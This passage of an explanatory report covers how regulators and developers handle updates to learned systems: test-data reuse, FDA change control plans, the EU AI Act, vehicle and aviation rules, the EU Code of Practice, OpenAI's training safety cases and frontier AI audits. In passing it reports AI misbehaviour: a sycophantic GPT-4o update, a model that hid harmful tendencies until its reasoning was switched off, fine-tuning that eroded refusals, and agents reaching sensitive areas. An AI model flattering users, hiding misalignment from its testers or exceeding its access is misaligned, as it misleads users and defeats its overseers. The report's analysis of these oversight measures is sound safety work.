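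Even a "pass" or "fail" result reveals something about the test data. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who saw only those results. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, tested each on the same 100 cases, and kept changing the model in whatever direction had passed. With no correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. By the end, the test results indicated that the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. This developer was trying to exploit the test, so the result illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how often honest teams run into it.

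The usual correction is to divide the permitted chance of error among all the tests that might take place. This gets expensive quickly, because each proposal can depend on every earlier verdict. Fifteen updates allow 32,767 possible tests, and an equal split of a 10% error allowance leaves each with about 3 in a million. Hardly any real improvement could pass so strict a test on a small set. Feng and colleagues get more out of the same data in three ways:

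- When an update passes, its share of the error allowance goes to later tests.
- The calculation takes account of how similar successive models are, since near-identical models make near-identical mistakes.
- The developer describes a planned series of updates in advance, and updates close to the plan pay a smaller penalty.

In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 honest attempts at improvement, the method with a declared plan approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two for the equal split, and reached a final AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. The ranking was the same on intensive-care records, where the model predicted dangerous falls in blood pressure.

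This remedy works statistically because the developer learns only whether an update passed. Safety engineers will find that restriction hard to accept, because when the detector misses someone, they will want to see the pictures. A manufacturer could keep two sets of scenes, one for investigation and one that stays sealed until a release. Once anyone opens the sealed set to examine a miss, its scenes belong in the investigation set.

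Replacing the test set avoids overuse but makes results harder to compare, since a better score may just mean an easier test. A group at the FDA, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separates the two effects with three measurements:

- *Learning* is the new model's score on the new test set minus the old model's score on that set.
- *Potential* is the old model's score on the old set minus its score on the new set, so it is high when the new set is harder.
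- *Retention* is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets.

The change in the headline score equals learning minus potential. Suppose version 1.0 finds 95% of people in daytime frames but only 88% in a new set that includes the night shift, where version 1.1 finds 94%. The headline score drops by one point (95 to 94), but learning is six points (94 − 88) and potential is seven (95 − 88), so the update helped a lot on a harder test. If version 1.1 also finds only 92% in the old daytime frames, only retention shows that loss, which is the result that matters to the day shift.

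Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on X-ray images, with artificial shifts from one group of patients to another. In the run with the fastest shifts, the best headline score came at the step with the lowest potential, which suggests that the test had become easier. Their retention score gives each test set about 61% of the weight of the next newer one, because they assume that old data gradually stop being relevant. They allow other weights, and a safety case would need them because daytime frames should keep their weight while people still work on floor A by day.

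### Making the work fit the size of the change

A manufacturer that follows AMLAS, York's six-stage method for learned components, would have to repeat the whole process after each retraining, even if it reused scenes carefully. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues want the effort to be proportionate to the change. They take the idea from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze most of a trained network and retrain only some of its layers. Engineers would likewise keep parts of the safety case fixed and reassess the rest.

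The proposal has three stages. During initial development, engineers build the safety case with AMLAS and go through its contexts, assumptions and evidence to decide what to monitor. For a speech recogniser trained on adults, for example, they would add a monitor for children's voices. The second stage begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. People assess the effect on the safety case and may find that restricting the model's use is enough, without retraining. Otherwise they plan the retraining and the new assurance work together, choosing a way to retrain that keeps as much of the safety argument valid as possible. In the last stage they retrain the model, repeat the relevant parts of AMLAS, and update the monitors.

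Some evidence would carry over quite safely. If the manufacturer adds night images to the training set, it doesn't have to check the labels on the daytime images again. Sn1 would carry over less safely, even if the early layers are frozen. Freezing them preserves how the network picks out edges and shapes, but the retrained layers determine whether those shapes are classified as a person, and the miss rate depends on that classification.

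Freezing can also defeat the purpose of an update, because an update that is easy to reassure people about may not have learned much. Burgon and colleagues froze all but the last layer in one of their X-ray experiments. The model retained most of what it had learned about earlier patients, but its performance on new patients never caught up, and its overall score declined over four updates.

Picardi and colleagues illustrate their shorter process but did not take a model through an update, compare the effort with a full repeat of AMLAS, or check whether the process missed anything. They acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partially assuring a model that learns in increments. They also accept that nobody may be able to predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model, and experiments in which slight fine-tuning weakened language models' safety support this. If so,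 their premise has a problem, because the size of a change is a poor basis for deciding how much to retest. Measured effects, such as the number and location of negative flips, would be a better basis, but the manufacturer has to run the tests to get them.

### Miles driven by earlier releases

Driverless-car companies reuse old evidence on a large scale, because their safety records combine miles driven under many software releases. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Its total includes miles driven through January 2025, regardless of which release the cars were using.

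One objection to pooling crash data across releases is that a long record can hide a bad release, and a passenger rides in a car running only one. Imagine a fleet with 50 crashes in 50 million miles, whose next release doubles the crash rate to two per million miles. After another 5 million miles and about ten more crashes, the published pooled rate will have risen by only 9%, from 1.00 to 1.09 per million miles.

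A crash record can also miss a new hazard. A Waymo release in August 2025 led cars to drive past stopped school buses, but nobody was injured, so it added nothing to injury counts.

The best argument for pooling evidence across software releases is that without it there would be no useful statistics on the worst outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet causes less than one death per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would take almost three years to cover that distance, and if its software changed every six weeks, each release would cover only 12 million miles. Successive releases also share much, including the company's engineers, sensors and pre-release tests, so the pooled record can be evidence about the process that produces them.

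Littlewood and colleagues describe the standard mathematics for an argument of this kind. It treats the failure rates of a company's systems as draws from a single distribution, which reflects the quality of its development process. An assessor estimates the distribution from past systems and treats the new system as one more draw. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the assessor has to choose starting beliefs about the distribution, which is hard, and show that the old systems and their surroundings are similar enough to the new ones, which is often harder. A company that moves to new cities, adds motorways or replaces its main driving model weakens the case for similarity, even as its total mileage grows.

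The reply is sound, but it only supports a claim about a company's typical release, and the latest release could still be worse than that. If the company published miles and crashes separately for each release, outsiders could look for a sudden change, at least in minor collisions and hard braking, which happen often enough to count within a few weeks. For deaths, the company would still have to argue from its earlier releases and explain why the latest one is comparable.

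## Which updates regulators and developers let through without a new case

A company that releases new driving software every six weeks can't wait months each time for an official to read a revised safety case, so regulators let some updates through without a revised case. Their rules differ mainly in who decides that an update stays within what somebody has already approved, and whether they decide before or after the release.

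### Approving a medical device's future changes

The clearest system of advance approval is the American one for medical devices. A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes in its first application, and if the FDA approves the plan along with the device, it can make those changes without applying again. The legal basis is section 515C of the federal law on drugs and devices, under which "a supplemental application shall not be required" for a change that fits an approved plan. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft covering all kinds of devices, reprints the section.

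Devices that contain AI have their own guidance. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates to 18 August 2025. It replaced the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and kept the same three parts. If the factory vehicle were a medical device, its manufacturer might fill them in like this:

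| Part of the plan | What it contains | A version for the factory detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, and the characteristics and performance of the device after each one | Retrain on night-shift images from floor A, with at least 100 lux at floor level and the same camera |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set beforehand | No misses in 3,000 new night scenes, and a brake signal within 0.2 seconds |
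| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests deal with the risks | Dim light may cause false alarms, so film 500 scenes with nobody in the path and count them |

The manufacturer sets the pass marks before version 1.1 exists, so a disappointing result can't influence them. Version 1.1 took 0.35 seconds to signal the brake, so it would have failed this protocol even if it had detected everyone. The pass mark for misses is also absolute, which protects against bio-creep.

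The FDA recommends that a plan contain "only a limited number of modifications that are specific" and that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The agency's 2019 discussion paper, which first proposed these plans, described a hypothetical app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions from smartphone photographs. Its maker could plan to extend the app to other phones with suitable cameras, because it could specify the cameras and test the results. But the plan would not let it release a version for patients to use at home, even if the model were almost the same. Patients would take worse pictures and might misunderstand the answer, and nobody had assessed those risks.

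### What a plan does not cover

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application. In the December 2024 text, the manufacturer works through the flowchart itself. If the plan lists the change and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, it records its analysis in its own quality system and releases the update. Three kinds of change do not qualify:

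- **A change that the plan does not list.** The manufacturer falls back on the ordinary rules and asks whether the change is significant enough to need an application.
- **A listed change that the manufacturer carries out differently.** Examples are retraining on data from another source, or releasing a model that missed its pass mark. This will probably need a new application, because the FDA agreed to the change only together with those tests.
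- **A change to the plan itself.** A manufacturer that wants to lower a pass mark generally has to submit the revised plan for review along with the device.

If a manufacturer breaks the plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and could have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. But a manufacturer may decide not to make a planned change, so abandoning a retrained model that fails its tests is not an offence.

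Another safeguard applies to devices that reach the market as substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a plan, the new device must match the version that the FDA reviewed, without the changes made under the plan. A competitor therefore can't use a version changed by several updates as its standard unless the FDA has cleared that version in a new application. When reviewing such an application, the agency does not intend to examine the earlier planned changes again, but it asks for a summary of them and of the device's current performance.

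The FDA approves the list and the tests in advance, but it does not normally see the retrained model before it is used on patients. It relies on the manufacturer to apply the tests with sound judgement and honesty, and to keep records that an inspector can check later. To inform users, the FDA recommends that the label mention the plan and, after an update, describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance.

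### Few devices have one

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

Of the 43 plans, 90% described the modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Only 72% had all four. Dabek's team worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in confidential files. But a doctor who looked up an incomplete plan could not find out everything the manufacturer may change and how it will test the result. Plans that covered notification most often used a change to the label or instructions (70%). Only a third of them used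 a message in the device's own interface, which a busy user is more likely to see.

Manufacturers may still have updated the other 751 devices, after applying again for each significant change or judging the changes too small to need an application. Dabek and colleagues call the low number of plans a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to barriers that nobody has yet identified. A manufacturer has reason to hesitate, since it must work out the tests for an update it may never make, and a disputed plan can complicate the first application, although the FDA can authorise the device if the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The count also does not show how well updates under these plans have turned out, which matters more for safety than the number of plans.

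The FDA may extend advance approval to devices without AI. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final version of the guidance for all medical devices among the priorities for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea but usually leaves the decision with the company. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, including those for data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must repeat this after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance or "results in a modification to the intended purpose".

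Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this documentation to include a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant.

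This sounds much like the American plan, except that the provider does the assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. It writes the description of future changes, decides whether it is good enough, and later decides whether an update fits it. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. In the remaining cases, an authority might not examine the provider's reasoning until something has gone wrong.

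It is also unclear how the rules treat a planned change with an unplanned effect. Suppose they applied to the factory detector, and the provider had written "monthly retraining on new images" in the documentation. The provider would have planned the retraining but not the braking for shadows, and could argue that the update is exempt because it foresaw the change. The better reading is probably that the exemption covers only the effects the provider described, since Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system *and its performance*. On that reading, a description without performance limits exempts very little. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could usefully settle this question.

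Nobody has yet had to rely on the exemption, because the duties have not started. Under the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system already on the market when its duties start generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so its provider has a reason to call the next retraining insignificant or to put it off.

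A customer can also become responsible for an update. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. A hospital that fine-tuned a purchased triage model on its own patients' data could take on these duties even if it had no plans to sell the model.

### Software updates for road vehicles

The AI Act leaves road vehicles and aircraft largely to their own laws. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer can sell a model of car only after an authority has checked a representative vehicle against the technical regulations and granted *type approval*. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates to cars that already have this approval. It defines a software update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version" and includes changes to configuration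 parameters, so new weights for a detector would almost certainly count.

The authority does not review every package. It audits the manufacturer's *software update management system*, the procedures for deciding on, testing, recording and delivering updates, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must then work out:

1. whether the update affects any system that has type approval;
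2. whether it will "add, alter or enable any functions" that were absent or switched off at approval;
3. whether it affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

If the update changes something relevant to the approval, the manufacturer has to consult the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. Otherwise the manufacturer can decide to release the update itself, as long as it keeps the records. A code number for the approved software helps an inspector see which version a car should be running, much as the factory could compare C1 with its list of installed files.

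These three steps are a change impact analysis, so they have the usual weakness of relying on someone to realise that a change in one function affects another. A careful engineer working through the third step might have found the connection behind Waymo's school-bus fault, but nothing in the procedure would have pointed to it.

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards instead of seeking type approval, and the regulator can order a recall if a vehicle later proves to have a safety defect. Waymo therefore needed no federal permission for its faulty release. This system lets good updates through quickly, but it exposes road users to bad ones until somebody notices. In Waymo's case, roughly three months passed before every car had a fix.

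The voluntary standard UL 4600 fills part of the gap. A developer that follows it must use safety performance indicators, update its safety case when the product changes, and have an independent assessor examine the case. The standard sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk and gives no official the power to stop a release. In practice, compliance depends on the company's own discipline and on outsiders, such as insurers or cities, asking to see the case.

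The new UN regulation on automated driving will make safety cases part of type approval. Governments have until the end of January 2027 to object, so it does not yet bind anyone. The main difficulty with a retrained driving model will be deciding whether the safety case that the authority accepted still describes the car. Regulation 156 was written with more ordinary software in mind, for which a manufacturer can usually list the functions an update changes.

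### Aircraft and the frozen model

Aviation has the strictest rule. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983/ED-324) that covers models developers train before use and then freeze. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also excludes systems that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays the same after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. The FAA expects to approve learned AI first.

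A frozen model can still be updated, but the retrained version is a new design and needs approval before it flies. American law already classes a design change as minor if it has "no appreciable effect on the weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics" or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. The authority must approve major changes, but a company can approve a minor change itself, using a method the authority has accepted, before it submits any supporting data.

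Even aviation regulators let some updates through on a company's own judgement that they are minor. For a seat cover or a reading light, an engineer can justify that judgement by looking at the part. But nobody can tell whether retraining a detector has an appreciable effect on its reliability until they have tested it, and by then they have done much of the work that the minor class was meant to save. The cautious answer is to treat every retraining as major. That is practical for a model that changes every two years but hardly so for one that changes every month, so the rule probably also discourages updates that would have made aircraft safer.

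### Reports on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no fixed intended use, so an authority can't ask whether an update stays within it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, instead bases its rule for updates on whether the reasons for accepting the risk still hold. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each of its most advanced models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

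The developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives examples:

- one of the conditions described in the report has come about;
- the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer;
- people are using the model in new ways, or companies have built it into new products;
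- a serious incident or a near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one;
- better testing methods have appeared, or the old tests turn out to be poor evidence about real use.

Several of these can occur without a new version number. For example, a developer that gives an unchanged model access to a web browser may have to reopen its report, which a rule based on the model's version would not require. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time to do so after learning of the problem.

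A signatory must also provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. OpenAI has adopted these duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the AI Act and California's law on the most advanced models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company will reassess at least every six months whether its reports need updating, and will revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. This commitment to reassess reports is weaker than the Code's requirement to update them, although the Code's exceptions narrow the difference.

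### Relying on an older model's report

How far a developer can rely on an old model's assessment for a new model depends on whether the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The developer judges this separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons, by comparing the new model with a *safe reference model*. The reference is normally a model that has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, but a model on the market before the Code appeared can also qualify. The comparison must meet four conditions: the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about; the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant lightweight tests; no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would be expected to increase the risk; and the developer has no other reason to think the risk has grown. If all four hold,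 the developer can skip the six-monthly update and doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

Comparing a model with its predecessor makes sense for dangerous knowledge, because a model that knows less about pathogens is unlikely to give more help with bioweapons. The comparison works less well for a model's own misbehaviour, because two models with equal test scores can behave very differently when an operator tries to stop them. The condition about tendencies is supposed to cover this, but it excludes only *known* differences. In Kaplan's experiments, a model trained on harmful medical advice seemed to behave well until its reasoning was switched off, so a developer that had tested it only with reasoning on would have known of no difference.

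In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a developer's later training of its own model as part of the same model's life. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to measure and spares thousands of small firms from legal duties they could not meet, but it is a poor guide to safety. Fine-tuning on booking messages made chat models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and it would have used only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

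California's law is looser. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, and the developer initially decides whether a modification is substantial.

### Before training continues

All these rules apply to a product that someone wants to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation earlier, before any frontier *reinforcement learning* run continues. In such a run, a scoring program rewards the model's better attempts at tasks, so the model's behaviour keeps changing until the run ends. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

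The documentation has to cover the training, the sealed environment in which the model works, and the monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how the decision is then made. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

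Approval can lapse while a run is under way. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, may have made the safety case invalid. These requirements address a gap in safety case diagrams, which can mark part of a case as invalid but don't oblige anyone to stop the run.

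The guidelines also address how problems can pass between models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring another model's answers. Suppose a company withdraws a model in March but has already used it to score answers during the training of a model due for release in June. The June model's safety case could be affected even though its own developers changed nothing, and an impact analysis of the June model alone would not reveal the cause.

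The weakness is that the reviewers are OpenAI's own executives, some of whom are responsible for getting the model finished. The company tries to offset this by counting the safety case and the handling of incidents in the performance reviews of the leaders in charge, and by giving internal oversight bodies and auditors access. But no outsider has a veto. OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them. They came out within a day of its announcement that it had paused training of its latest model, after growing reports of AI agents that had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI may well have meant what it wrote under that pressure, but following the recommendations will be harder when the pressure has eased and a competitor is about to release something.

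### Reviews at different speeds

Outside auditors could supply the missing independence, but an audit ages quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion about a leading AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding carry explicit assumptions and validity conditions, and that it lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The frequency of review should depend on how fast each part of the company changes:

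| What changes | Examples | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Governance, safety culture | A deep assessment at regular intervals |
| In large steps | New releases, serious incidents | A review that the event triggers |
| All the time | The behaviour of the hosted model, drift in its configuration | Continuous automated monitoring |

Such monitoring would help most with hosted models that change without notice. An auditor who sent the same few hundred prompts every night could notice an unannounced switch to a new version, and customers could then repeat their own tests. The monitoring would show only that something had changed, so somebody would still have to find out whether the change mattered. A monitor that raised an alert at every rewording would soon be easy to ignore.

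Auditors can't yet do everything the proposal asks for. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor verifies rather than taking the company's word for it. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lowest level, an auditor who sees that a model has changed may depend on its developer to explain how.

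### Four ways to describe what may change

The rules use different limits, and the same update can pass under one and fail under another:

| Rule | What an update has to stay within | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Listed changes, pass marks and the intended use | The FDA in advance, then the manufacturer for each update |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The changes and performance fixed at the first assessment | Usually the provider |
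| UN Regulation 156 | The features relevant to type approval | The manufacturer, under procedures that an authority audits |
| US rules for road vehicles | Federal standards, with no safety defect | The manufacturer, then the regulator after release |
| Draft aviation standards | One frozen model | The aviation authority, except for minor changes |
| EU Code of Practice | The reasons why the risk is acceptable | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |
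| OpenAI's training guidelines | The safety case for the training run | Senior executives, each with a veto |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The conditions attached to the audit finding | The auditor |

A limit on the *model* would stop the factory's version 1.1, with its slow brake signal, because the weights are different, but it would also stop a version that was better in every way. A limit on *intended use* would let version 1.1 through, since the detector still looks for people on floor A. It would also have let through the GPT-4o update that flattered users, because ChatGPT's purpose had not changed. A limit on *performance* would stop version 1.1 only if the limit covers response time. A limit on *process* would let version 1.1 through if the right people followed the right steps, so its value depends entirely on what those steps require them to check.

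A limit on intended use is too weak by itself, but it is useful alongside a performance limit, because pass marks mean little without a statement of where and for whom the device has to reach them. The FDA's plan combines both limits with a list of permitted changes, which makes it the most demanding of the rules that still allow quick updates. It is also the only one in the table under which an official reads the tests for a future update before the company has a retrained model to defend.

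### Behaviour that nobody planned for

The main objection to advance approval is that a plan can list changes to a model but not the unforeseen changes in behaviour they cause. For example, developers may list retraining on night images without foreseeing that the new detector will trigger braking for shadows or miss people crouching beside the racks.

A defender of advance approval can answer that a plan only needs tests that would detect the new behaviour, not a prediction of it. The slow detector fails a timing test whether or not anyone expected it to be slow. A model that does only one narrow job need not require many such tests. A detector can miss a person, report one who is not there, put a person in the wrong place, or respond too late. An engineer can write a test for each of these failures without knowing which one the next retraining will cause. The same is true of a program that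 reads a scan and returns one number. There is no short list of the ways an assistant that talks to millions of people can fail. Advance approval is therefore much easier to defend for the devices that now have it than for general-purpose models.

Even a narrow model can fail where people don't expect it to. Version 1.1 might meet every pass mark on average and still miss crouching workers if few of the test scenes show anyone crouching. Adding such scenes would help, but someone has to think of them first.

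The objection also applies to any review before release, since a new safety case relies on tests that somebody had to think of. The GPT-4o update had no plan approved in advance, and it still passed OpenAI's checks. Advance approval has a narrower drawback, which is that nobody gets the chance to examine the finished model and ask a question that was not in the plan. A protocol made up only of pass marks provides no way to record or act on unease like that of OpenAI's expert testers.

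A plan could help catch problems it did not anticipate by including an open-ended examination. A few people who did not train the model would read a random sample of its outputs and have the power to stop the release. If 1% of the outputs show something strange, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The readers would not need a list of hazards, but they would have to recognise a problem when they saw it, and flattery is easy to miss when reading one answer at a time. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 outputs would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance of catching it, which is too many to read by hand. OpenAI's dissenting report and individual vetoes serve the same purpose for a training run, because they let someone object for a reason that the documentation did not anticipate.

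An expiry date also applies even when the author failed to foresee what would change, whereas validity conditions and listed modifications help only if the author thought of the right ones. A certificate under Regulation 156 lasts three years, and under the Code a new report is due every six months, but neither period has much to do with how often the models change. A developer that releases a major update every ten weeks would release two between reports and about fifteen during the life of one certificate. For a model that changes often, a fixed number of updates would be a better limit. The manufacturer could make, say, five planned changes before someone outside the company had to examine the updated model.
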